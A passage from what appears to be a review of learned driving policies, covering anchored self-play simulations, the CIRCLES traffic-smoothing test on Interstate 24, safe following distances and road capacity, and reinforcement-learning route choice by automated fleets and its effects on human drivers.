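In other respects replay is too lenient. In replay, two cars cannot wait for each other indefinitely, so the "both wait" outcome of the two-convention example never appears in the results. Replay also leaves out cases where a recorded driver would brake hard for a car that cuts in and be hit from behind. These are among the harms that an odd but skilful driving policy is most likely to cause.

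Distelzweig and colleagues note that their simulator, PufferDrive, does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. It therefore omits much of what determines who goes first on real roads, and the anchored policy's inputs contain neither lights nor signs. The policy can learn from recordings that people slow down at certain kinds of junction, but not that a red light is the reason. If it drives through a junction on red and hits nobody, the test records a success. The videos of it yielding are encouraging, but the researchers, unlike the Tartu team, did not count which car went first in staged encounters.

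The simulated cars are also unusually agile: they can turn by up to 30 degrees in a tenth of a second and brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit of a real car on a dry road. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) found that policies in PufferDrive can raise their safety scores with manoeuvres harsher than those of aggressive human drivers. That study used a different model of how cars move, but the same concern applies here. It casts more doubt on the absolute collision rates than on the comparison between policies, because all the self-play policies drove equally agile cars.

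To find harder cases, Cornelisse and colleagues picked the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's recorded path crossed the most other paths. They ran each scene ten times, with replayed people and then with cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The table gives the at-fault collision rates.

| Policy | Human driving data | Replayed people | Intelligent Driver Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
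| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 2.7% | Not reported |

In these scenes, the anchored policies with at least 30 minutes of data had collision rates of 2.1% to 2.8%, several times higher than in ordinary scenes. The researchers note that some of these collisions were practically unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly. The anchored policies kept the same lead over pure self-play but not over imitation, whose 2.7% rate is within their range, although the researchers write that the lead held over both. The imitation model's main weakness was completing only 43% of these scenes, compared with more than 93% for the anchored policies.

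In the last column, where the other cars react, three hours of human data lowered the at-fault rate only from 3.8% to 3.6%, well within the margin of error. The human data seems to help most when the policy is tested on recordings of the same kind as those the data came from. This is a reason to expect a smaller benefit on a real road, but it does not prove that the benefit would disappear, because the Intelligent Driver Model is a poor substitute for a human driver.

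### From 200 scenes to 50,000

Cornelisse and colleagues trace the idea of an anchor to earlier work on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, in which anchored agents coordinated better with human partners. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied it to driving with almost the same formula and the same 30 minutes of data. Their anchored policy collided in 14.65% of replay tests on new scenes, compared with 27.30% for pure self-play. These figures include collisions that were not the policy's fault.

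The older study's simulator was slow, so its policies were trained on only 200 scenes and about 140 million steps, which took five days. The 2026 version ran more than a hundred times as many steps in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The total collision rate in replay is now 2.0% with the anchor and 2.7% without it. The older test put the policy in control of a random car, but the drop is far too large for that difference to explain all of it. Faster simulation and more scenes appear to have reduced collisions much more than the human data did.

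*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger anchor, a large imitation model trained on human driving. The anchor receives the whole scene as input, while the policy receives only what is near its own car. The penalty also runs in the opposite direction, D_KL(π ‖ τ). It is steepest when the policy takes actions to which the anchor assigns very low probability, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty is steepest when the policy rules out something that people often do. Chang and colleagues also rewarded each action according to its probability under the anchor, but this added little.

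The main measure of success was realism, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for pure self-play, 0.716 for the 2024 method and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. An anchor that scored only 0.636 produced a policy that scored 0.732.

Realism is a doubtful measure of safety, though. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the SPACeR car lost points for continuing along the road, although that was a good choice. *ReactSim-Bench* found that models with better realism scores did not necessarily react better to an unexpected move by the tested car. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model scored highest on realism but had more collisions than the anchored policies.

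SPACeR may be more useful as a source of test traffic. Its cars respond to the tested vehicle, and it simulates 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for an imitation model. Chang and colleagues used it to score 38 driving programs and found that its scores agreed less with scores from replayed traffic than an imitation model's scores did. They interpret this as a sign that their traffic is more reactive. They may be right, but unrealistic reactions would also reduce agreement with replay, so only a comparison with real drivers could settle the question.

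### Moving to a city that drives on the other side

Anchoring a policy to human data from one city causes a problem when a company expands to another, because people drive differently from place to place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy could adapt without recordings of local drivers. Its method, NOMAD, first fits a policy to 3,200 recorded scenes from one city, such as Boston. It then builds a simulator of the new city from its lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and places cars and destinations on the map automatically. The policy trains in this simulator by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the driving behaviour it learned in the first city.

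Without any practice in Singapore, the Boston policy reached its destination in 42% of scenes there. With NOMAD, it succeeded in more than 90%. A policy that imitated 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore itself managed only 55%. The breakdown of failures shows where the gain came from:

| Cause of failure in Singapore | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
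| Collision, with or without leaving the road | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

So NOMAD mostly taught the policy to follow unfamiliar roads. It also changed one convention, which side of the road to drive on. A policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, still kept left in Boston and crashed head-on into another car. After NOMAD, the cars kept right and all reached their destinations. As with TerraZero's policies, the direction of traffic came from the map.

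Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture, which the map does not show, remains difficult to capture this way, and they do not claim that the policy is ready for real roads. In their main evaluation, the adapted policy controlled every vehicle, so its low collision rate describes how it drives among copies of itself. The penalty could also preserve a Boston habit that Singapore's drivers do not expect. However, realism, measured against recorded driving in Singapore, improved from 0.68 to about 0.76, which suggests that the policy adapted its Boston driving at least somewhat.

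### The missing test with live drivers

No one appears to have published a test of anchored self-play with live human drivers, either on a road or in a driving simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to real roads an open question.

The closest road test is in *DriveZero*, a report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi. Its team put a self-play policy with no human anchor on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. Self-play had made little difference in their benchmark, but they chose it for the real cars because they considered replayed and formula-driven traffic too unlike real drivers. The report gives no distance driven, number of interventions or crash rate for the fleet, so the test shows that such a policy can control a real car in traffic, but not how safely.

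*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) had fifty licensed drivers from the New York area meet automated cars in virtual reality at a four-way junction with yield signs. One type of automated car decided when to yield using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers. That car did not learn by self-play, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare a pure self-play policy with an anchored one without putting anyone at risk.

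## One hundred cars with automated speed control on a Tennessee highway

In November 2022, thousands of commuters on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, shared the road with 100 cars that had experimental speed controllers, some of which were learned. The controllers' task was simpler than that of the driving policies trained by self-play, because they set only the car's speed and left steering and lane changes, which can also slow or endanger others, to the driver. The researchers, known as the CIRCLES consortium, wanted to know whether a few such cars could smooth out jams for everyone behind them.

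### How a small dip in speed becomes a jam

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road while the cars in it move forwards. It often has no visible cause. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts a moment late and brakes harder, and further back people come to a stop. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes how Sugiyama and colleagues deliberately produced such a jam in 2008. Twenty-two drivers went round an unobstructed closed loop in a steady flow, and small fluctuations in their driving were enough to cause a jam.

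A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. If each driver instead enlarges a dip in speed by 10% and one car slows by 1 m/s, the tenth car behind it slows by 1.1¹⁰ m/s, or about 2.6 m/s. If every tenth car has a controller that damps waves, the nine human drivers between two controlled cars multiply a dip by 1.1⁹, or 2.36. To stop the growth, each controlled car must pass on no more than 1/2.36, or 42%, of the dip it receives. The limit falls to 10% with one controlled car in 25 and to under 5% with one in 33, so when controlled cars are rare, each must absorb almost all of a wave.

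Korbmacher and colleagues give the exact condition for a general car-following rule. Close to steady traffic, a following car's acceleration is roughly

a × (extra gap) + b × (own extra speed) + c × (extra speed of the car in front),

where "extra" means the difference from the steady value. The line is string stable if a > 0, b < 0 and b² − c² ≥ 2a. Take a simple car that ignores the speed of the car in front, so that c = 0. It aims for a time gap of T seconds and corrects its speed over a characteristic time τ. Then a = 1/(Tτ) and b = −1/τ, and the condition becomes T ≥ 2τ. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, τ can be at most 0.75 seconds.

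The same car always settles to a steady speed behind a leader that holds a steady speed, whatever T and τ are. A design that causes jams in a long line would therefore pass a test with one follower and a steady leader.

### Factory cruise controls that amplified waves

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar or a similar sensor to follow the car in front at a chosen time gap. Most car models now on sale offer it. Early simulations were promising. In one from 2001, traffic jams almost disappeared when 20% of vehicles had a suitable version of ACC.

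A ring-road experiment that Stern and colleagues published in 2018 supports the same conclusion. About 20 people drove around the ring until stop-and-go waves formed. One car, about 5% of the vehicles, then switched on a smoothing controller, and the waves largely disappeared. The result is more convincing because the other drivers did not know the experiment's purpose. But nobody could change lanes on the ring. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, add that everyone drove below 30 mph and that the waves were about ten times as closely spaced as on a real highway.

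Measurements of commercial ACC systems gave the opposite result. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Gunter and colleagues tested seven models over more than 1,200 miles. Every model amplified disturbances at every setting. In a line of eight cars, a 6 mph drop in speed grew to 19 mph, and the last car slowed so much that its ACC could no longer operate. If the first car made the initial drop and the other seven each enlarged it by the same proportion, each added about 18%, more than the 10% in the worked example.

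Other teams found the same with five cars from four makers in Sweden and with ten cars in Hungary. In the Swedish test, the systems took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react. A team that drove seven ACC cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads found that lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that the cars risked colliding. Korbmacher and colleagues blame the makers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond. Longer time gaps between cars helped in some tests.

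If each car in a mixed line multiplies a dip in speed by its own factor, the wave grows when the product of the factors exceeds one, so one car that damps waves well can make up for a few that enlarge them. Mixing can also reduce stability. One early simulation found that ACC cars were string stable among themselves but had trouble staying so when mixed with human drivers.

Recent measurements of factory systems are scarce. The latest in Korbmacher and colleagues' review date from 2021, and *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) still bases its claim that commercial ACC is string unstable on tests from 2019 and 2021. Makers may have improved their systems since then. One remedy is for cars to share data by radio. In a 2014 comparison, four cars amplified waves with ordinary ACC but damped them when they also shared data. As with reservation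 intersections, this works only if the other cars have compatible equipment.

### Five mornings on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES team wanted to damp traffic waves using cars much like those on sale, among drivers who had not agreed to cooperate. Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) argue in *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* that this must be tested on a real road, because no model adequately captures how other drivers respond to a team of automated vehicles.

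During the morning rush hour from November 14 to 18, 2022, the team sent 100 cars of three makes around a loop that included about five miles of I-24. The cars covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours of driving. At most 86 were on the test stretch at the same time, and at most 58 were heading into Nashville with the experimental control on. On Friday, one of the cars passed any given point about every 22 seconds. They made up 2.0% to 2.7% of all traffic, or 2.7% to 3.6% in the three lanes they used. In the worked example, a controller in one car out of 28 would have to remove more than 92% of each wave.

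*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a control system with two layers. A central program called the speed planner combined commercial traffic data with reports from the fleet and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in each car then adjusted the car's speed using its factory sensors. On some car models the controller could request a particular acceleration, but on others it could only change the set speed of the factory cruise control, so two cars with the same target speed could respond differently.

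Nice and colleagues left the factory safety systems on. If the experimental program stalled or the car lost its connection, the factory cruise control took over again. Staff at the field headquarters could also disable any car's controller remotely.

### How the team trained a learned controller

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a controller that members of the team developed for this stretch of I-24. They do not say whether this version ran in the November test.

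In training, the simulator replayed the recorded speed of a real car on I-24. The learned controller drove the car behind it, followed by 24 simulated drivers. These drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. The researchers chose only four recordings, all with strong changes of speed, and trained on 50-second excerpts. The replayed car cannot react to the controlled car, but this is less of a problem here than in tests of complete driving policies, because a driver rarely reacts much to the car behind.

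The policy takes as input the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. It also receives the planner's target speeds for the car's current position and for points 200 metres, 500 metres and one kilometre ahead. These targets are based on traffic data that arrive about three minutes late. The policy does not communicate directly with other controlled cars.

At each step the reward is

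r = −0.06E − 0.02a² − 0.6L − 0.005(h/v)

- E is the average energy use of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it.
- a is the controlled car's acceleration.
- L is 1 if the gap is outside set limits, and 0 otherwise.
- h/v is the gap divided by the speed, which gives the time gap in seconds. This term applies only above a small minimum gap and speed.

A four-second time gap therefore incurs a penalty of 0.02, the same as accelerating or braking at 1 m/s². Leaving room to absorb a traffic wave increases the policy's reward, but each extra second of gap reduces it slightly.

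The reward has no separate penalty for collisions. As with the robot vehicles at junctions, a fixed rule handles most of that risk. The policy can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² and brake at up to 3 m/s². If the gap in metres falls to

6 × [v × (1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead]

or less, where v is the car's speed and v_lead the speed of the car in front, the rule applies the full 3 m/s² of braking. The formula exaggerates the car's own speed to leave a margin. When both cars travel at 30 m/s, it keeps them at least 30 metres apart. A second rule makes the car accelerate if the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer.

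Lichtlé and colleagues tested the policy on six other recordings with 200 simulated vehicles. The table shows the gain in miles per gallon for the whole line of traffic. In half of the tests, other simulated drivers could cut in or leave the lane.

| Recording | 10% controlled, no lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
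| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 7.3% | 8.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| 5 (sharp slowdowns) | 22.6% | 15.8% | 17.1% | 8.4% |
| 6 (many waves) | 29.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 15.4% |

With 4% of vehicles controlled, lane changes halved the gain in miles per gallon in the fifth recording, but the average gain across all six recordings fell only from 11.1% to 9.2%. The researchers describe the best result with lane changes as an energy saving of over 15%, but it was a 15.4% increase in miles per gallon, which means 13.3% less fuel over the same distance. Traffic flow also fell by 5% in that run.

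### How many of the cars ran a learned controller

The published descriptions of the experiment do not show that all 100 cars drove themselves with learned policies, although short accounts can give that impression. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team tested several controllers during the week, some based on mathematical models and others on AI tools. Nice and colleagues count tens of software versions, six of which ran on 50 or more cars, but do not say which were learned and which were hand-designed. Korbmacher and colleagues say only that the team tested a learned controller within the fleet.

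The number is therefore unknown, and it could have changed from day to day because the team installed new software overnight. The two layers also complicate the count, because the speed planner could use learned or conventional methods. A car with a hand-designed controller might have followed a target speed that came partly from a learned method.

### The effect behind one car

The best-documented measurement comes from a single car, whose controller was designed from equations rather than learned. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes the controller. At each moment, it calculates three accelerations: one that keeps the car safe, one that brings it towards a target speed and one that anticipates what the car in front will do. It then uses the lowest.

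On November 16, the researchers drove a Toyota RAV4 with this controller in the third of four lanes while 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle around it. They compared the speed variance (the average squared difference from the mean speed) ahead of the car and behind it as one wave passed. The variance was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower, among those up to 400 metres behind. The typical deviation from the mean speed was therefore 4.4 m/s ahead of the car and 3.1 m/s behind it.

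The effect faded with distance:

| Cars included behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with the 1,400 metres ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 metres | 58% lower |
| Up to 600 metres | 52% lower |
| Up to 800 metres | 41% lower |
| Up to 1,000 metres | 22% lower |
| Up to 1,200 metres | 11% lower |
| Up to 1,400 metres | 5% higher |

String instability would predict this, since one car flattens the wave and the drivers behind it gradually build it up again. Even within 200 metres behind the car, the typical deviation was about 65% of what it was ahead. By the worked example's arithmetic, that reduction would not be enough to stop the wave from growing with one controlled car in ten. The comparison is rough, because the 10% figure was only an illustration and the 65% already includes some regrowth behind the car.

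Whether many such cars could keep a road smooth depends on their spacing. The fleet averaged about 10 m/s over the week. At that speed, one car every 22 seconds across three lanes means about one every 660 metres in each lane, close to the distance at which the RAV4's effect began to fade. So the fleet may have been nearly large enough, at least when most of its controllers were on.

Hayat and colleagues provide evidence from ordinary traffic, which most research on mixed autonomy lacks, but they describe only one wave on one morning. Waves also change as they travel, so traffic ahead of the RAV4 would have differed somewhat from traffic behind it even without the car's influence. The researchers checked the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, and found that the wave continued through it. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs with the controller on and off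 would be much stronger evidence.

### Energy savings, calculated and measured

Hayat and colleagues expected smoother traffic to use less fuel, but their main result concerns speed. For the learned controllers, Ji and colleagues list a 35% cut in carbon dioxide in simulations based on I-24 recordings and 12% to 16% with field data. Both figures come from an energy model that estimates fuel use from speed and acceleration, so even the field figure is not a direct measurement. The choice of model matters a good deal. For the ring-road experiment, Nice and colleagues cite energy savings of up to 40%, while Ji and colleagues list a 15% cut in carbon dioxide.

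Ji and colleagues also calculated the potential savings. They used nine weeks of camera data from I-24 in 2024 to reconstruct more than 500,000 trips through morning traffic. One trip of just under four miles took 13 minutes and went through eight waves. For each trip, a program found a smoother speed profile with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoothed car could never overtake the real car or fall more than a set distance behind it.

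With the gap limited to 0.1 miles (about 160 metres), passenger cars could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. A limit of 32 metres still allowed a cut of 6% to 11%. The potential reduction for trucks was two to three times that for cars. On the most congested day, the average reduction was only 2.5%, because smoothing a long, deep slowdown would require an enormous gap.

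These figures assume that the program has advance information about how traffic will move, which no real controller has. It is therefore surprising that the 12% to 16% listed for the learned controllers matches or slightly exceeds this calculated potential. Different energy models and traffic conditions could explain this, but it is a reason to treat the field figure as uncertain.

### Drivers who moved into the gaps

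A car absorbs a stop-and-go wave by slowing early to open a gap in front of it, then closing that gap while the traffic ahead stops and starts. Ji and colleagues note that the gap may need to be as long as 320 metres. It looks like free road to drivers in the next lane. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, people cut into such gaps and impatient drivers tailgated the controlled car.

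On I-24, a close cut-in could switch off Hayat and colleagues' controller without any action by the driver, who then had to restore a suitable gap manually before turning it back on. The controller also could not start below 20 mph. When it switched off in slow traffic, the driver did part of the smoothing by manually following its recommended speeds, which a researcher in the passenger seat read from the computer.

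A cut-in can also cause a smoothing car to start a new wave. Suppose Lichtlé and colleagues' controller is travelling at 15 m/s with 60 metres of clear road ahead, and a car doing 12 m/s moves into the middle of the gap. The fixed rule now requires a gap of 36 metres, but the new car is less than 30 metres away, so the controlled car brakes at 3 m/s² and everyone behind it has to react. A person might have just eased off, because at their current speeds the two cars would not touch for about ten seconds.

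Lichtlé and colleagues took the probability of cut-ins from I-24 data, which makes their simulation more realistic than one with a single closed lane. But in their model, the chance of a cut-in depends only on the gap size and the speed of the car in front. The model leaves out tailgating and drivers who grow impatient after following a slow car.

Smoother speeds therefore do not prove that the road was safer. Hayat and colleagues expected smoothing to reduce danger, and less hard braking behind the controlled car would probably help. Extra lane changes and tailgating could offset some of that benefit. The roadside cameras track every vehicle, so researchers could compare how often cut-ins and tailgating happen around controlled cars and around ordinary cars in the same traffic.

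### A formula for a safe following distance

How large the gap has to be for safety alone depends on how hard each car can brake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which also set out the principle about giving right of way, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its minimum following distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

- v is the speed of the car behind, and u the speed of the car in front.
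- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- a is the most the car behind might accelerate before it responds.
- b is the braking that the car behind will at least apply.
- B is the hardest braking possible for the car in front.

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

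Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². If it does, it covers 15.25 metres before braking. If both cars then brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs another 60 metres to stop and the front car needs 56, so the safe gap is about 19 metres. If the rear car may brake at only 4 m/s², its braking distance doubles to 120 metres and the safe gap grows to about 79 metres.

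In mixed traffic, the second case is more realistic to plan for. An automated car cannot determine how well the car in front can brake, and a wet road or a heavy load can weaken its own braking. One of the reservation designs requires the automated car to brake gently to protect a person following closely, which also takes more room in front.

The learned I-24 controller brakes at 3 m/s² at most. With the other values unchanged, the formula would require about 119 metres, but the controller's fixed rule keeps only 30 metres. The rule therefore cannot prevent every rear-end crash by itself. Lichtlé and colleagues add another safety layer when they put a controller in a real car, and on I-24 the factory safety systems and the driver could also brake harder.

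Hayat and colleagues' controller limits the car's speed with a similar formula, which compares the braking distances of the car and the one in front but has no term for response time. They prove that the controller avoids collisions as long as the car starts at a safe distance and nobody makes an unsafe lane change. On a busy highway, the second condition depends on other drivers. The controller also needs its sensor to detect the car in front. The sensor lost that car several times during the experiment, so the researchers had to add rules for what to do until the signal returned.

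### Safe gaps and road capacity

Larger gaps leave room for fewer cars. For cars five metres long at 30 m/s, a gap of 19 metres would allow about 4,500 cars an hour in one lane, and a gap of 79 metres about 1,300. At 10 m/s, the cautious formula requires only 14 metres, which would allow almost 1,900. So a lane of cautious cars could carry heavy traffic only by slowing down. Other drivers recover some of the lost capacity when they fill the gaps. In Lichtlé and colleagues' simulations, traffic flowed best when people could cut in, although the cut-ins usually reduced the energy savings where waves were strong.

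In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) studied the conflict in a simulated single lane. They trained a car-following policy on recordings of a California highway and gave it a target time gap. When 60% of the cars aimed for one second and the rest for longer gaps, the lane could carry 1,773 cars an hour. When 60% aimed for two seconds and the rest for shorter gaps, capacity was 15% lower, at 1,508.

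Their results also suggest that differences between cars reduce capacity even when the average gap stays the same. The average time gap is 1.5 seconds in each of these mixes of learned cars:

| Time gaps | Capacity in cars per hour |
|---|---|
| All at 1.5 seconds | 1,716 |
| 60% at 1.5 seconds, 20% each at 1 and 2 seconds | 1,683 |
| About a third each at 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds | 1,632 |

The widest mix carried 5% fewer cars than the uniform one. Kumar and colleagues do not make this comparison directly, and each figure appears to come from a single simulated line of traffic, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

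They also mixed learned cars with simulated human drivers at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Capacity rose from 1,596 cars an hour with no learned cars to 1,614 when half were learned, 1,632 when three quarters were, and 1,716 when all were. Converting the last quarter of the cars brought 70% of the gain, much as the largest savings at the Utah intersection came only when no human drivers remained. The simulated drivers again follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and no cars change lanes.

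Kumar and colleagues conclude that the gain does not compromise safety. Whether this holds depends on how hard the car in front can brake. Their learned cars brake at 4 m/s² at most. At 25 m/s, the top speed in the study's capacity tests, the safe-distance formula gives a minimum gap of 19 metres if the car in front has the same braking limit, and a one-second gap provides 25 metres. If the car in front is an ordinary car that can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum rises to 58 metres, more than the 50 metres that a two-second gap provides.

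## Automated vehicles that learn which route or lane to take

The learned controllers on the Tennessee highway set only a car's speed. Automated cars can also learn which road or lane to take. Road space is limited, so a car that learns to arrive sooner may make other people arrive later. The harm appears in travel times and in traffic that never settles from one day to the next, rather than in collision counts.

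Nearly all the studies of learned routes described below come from one group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. They use similar simulations and similar models of human drivers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### A fleet that crowds the faster route

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, model 1,000 commuters who choose between two routes across a river. Route A is short but fills up quickly, while route B is longer and has more room. With q cars on a route, the travel times in minutes are

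t_A = 5 × [1 + (q/500)²] and t_B = 15 × [1 + (q/800)²].

People in the model learn from their own past trips, but each also has a lasting preference for one route, so some stay on B even though it is slower. This example applies the formulas to round numbers. At first, 650 people take A and 350 take B. Then 100 of them, 65 from A and 35 from B, join a fleet whose operator wants the shortest average trip for its own cars. The operator sends all 100 along A.

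| Situation | Cars on A | Cars on B | Minutes by A | Minutes by B | Fleet average | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet | 650 | 350 | 13.5 | 17.9 | – | 15.0 |
| Fleet of 100 | 685 | 315 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Fleet of 100, after 20 people move to B | 665 | 335 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| Fleet of 800 | 612 | 388 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 14.9 | 14.6 |

The fleet's passengers save 0.6 minutes on average, while other people's trips take 0.4 minutes longer. Trips take almost a minute longer for the 585 people still driving on A, but the other people on B save about half a minute. The average trip for all 1,000 cars rises from 15.0 to 15.3 minutes.

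In the third row, 20 people who only slightly preferred A stop using it. This reduces the average loss for people, but it helps the fleet even more because those 20 drivers have made room for the fleet's vehicles.

A fleet of 800 with the same selfish goal acts differently. Sending every car by A would mostly delay the fleet itself, so it sends 318 of them by B. The 200 remaining people, split between the routes as before, then save more time than the fleet does. Within the fleet, passengers on B travel six minutes longer than those on A.

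Jamróz and colleagues simulated traffic in which people keep adapting. A selfish fleet started to benefit people once it made up about a quarter of the cars. Small fleets gained most when people's choices poorly matched actual travel times. When congestion was very heavy, no one could gain much.

### Six objectives in a Hungarian town

In these simulations the operator knows the formulas and predicts people's choices perfectly. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) instead had cars learn by trial and error in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. Each of 1,200 drivers could choose among three routes. For the first 1,000 days, all the drivers were human. The researchers then replaced 377 of them (31%) with automated cars, each training its own neural network. The remaining human drivers' habits stayed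 fixed for 3,000 days while the cars learned, and both groups adapted for the last 2,000 days.

The researchers repeated this with six different rewards. The table shows how average travel times changed from the days before the automated cars arrived to the end of the simulation.

| Objective | What each automated car tries to do | Automated cars | People | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
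| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and those of other automated cars | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen people's | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Lengthen people's trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

With each of the first four objectives, the automated cars saved time, people lost only about four seconds on a ten-minute trip, and traffic as a whole improved. Each figure is an average of just three runs. People's trips got shorter between some starting points and destinations, but between others the automated cars filled the best routes and pushed some people onto the longest one.

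The social cars behaved almost the same as the selfish ones, and the altruistic cars made traffic worse. An altruistic car's reward was based on the average travel time of the traffic around it. One car barely changes that average, so the car probably could not learn which of its choices had helped.

The malicious cars learned to cause harm. Some took the longest route because it has priority where the routes meet, which can cause queues on the other routes. The malicious cars delayed people more once people began adapting to them.

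### When several cars learn at once

The selfish cars in Csømør's simulation learned to save themselves time, but such learning is not guaranteed. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between a short route without priority and a longer route with priority. Traffic was best when everyone took the short route, and the simulated human drivers learned to take it. A single automated car quickly learned to do the same.

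The researchers then had ten cars learn at once. Five of the seven learning algorithms had not settled on the right route after up to 8,000 simulated days (nearly 22 years) of training. People's average trip time rose from 53 seconds to between 66 and 72 seconds. With some algorithms, the trouble began when only three to five cars were learning. Each car was trying to learn which route was faster while the other cars' choices kept changing the travel times.

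The other two algorithms found the short route as long as people's route choices stayed fixed. When people could also switch routes, traffic drifted towards the slower pattern, and people's trips averaged 74 seconds with one algorithm and 78 seconds with the other.

The same problem appeared in larger networks. In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced 40% of drivers with automated cars in simulations of two French towns, St. Arnoult and Provins, and the German city of Ingolstadt. After 6,000 days of training, the automated cars were usually slower than the people they had replaced. Only one of four algorithms beat human choices, and only in St. Arnoult, the smallest case. In both French towns, taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads worked better than any learned policy.

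Akman and colleagues write that people's trips became longer in every case. Their figures show increases of about 3% in St. Arnoult and under 2% in Provins. In Ingolstadt, however, people's average trip time stayed close to the original 4.21 minutes, so the automated cars there mainly made their own trips worse.

### Making a car count the delay it causes

One remedy is to include the delay that each car causes in its reward. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use

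r = −e − βm

where e is the car's own travel time and m is the total delay it causes to everyone else. To find m, they run the day again without that car and compare the other travel times. If a car's trip takes 10 minutes and it delays 30 others by six seconds each, m is 3 minutes. With β at 0.1, the reward is −10.3. Unlike the altruistic reward in Csömör, this isolates what one car did.

In a simulation of Ingolstadt where 40% of cars were automated and people never changed their habits, selfish routing made people's trips 1.7% longer. The new reward cut this increase by about a third, to 1.1%, while the automated cars kept their gain of about 3.8%. A larger β helped people more but slowed traffic as a whole.

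Cars that take others into account may also have longer trips themselves, which would give their owners a reason to switch the feature off. When only the 10% of automated cars with the most influence on traffic used the new reward, their trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter.

An earlier paper, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), reports that a similar reward also stops the instability. In the 22-driver test, it cut people's average trip from 64–70 seconds to about 51. But on those two routes, the choice that is best for each car is also best for everyone. In the St. Arnoult network, where those choices differ, the reward saved only five seconds out of a combined 27,494 for all 111 drivers.

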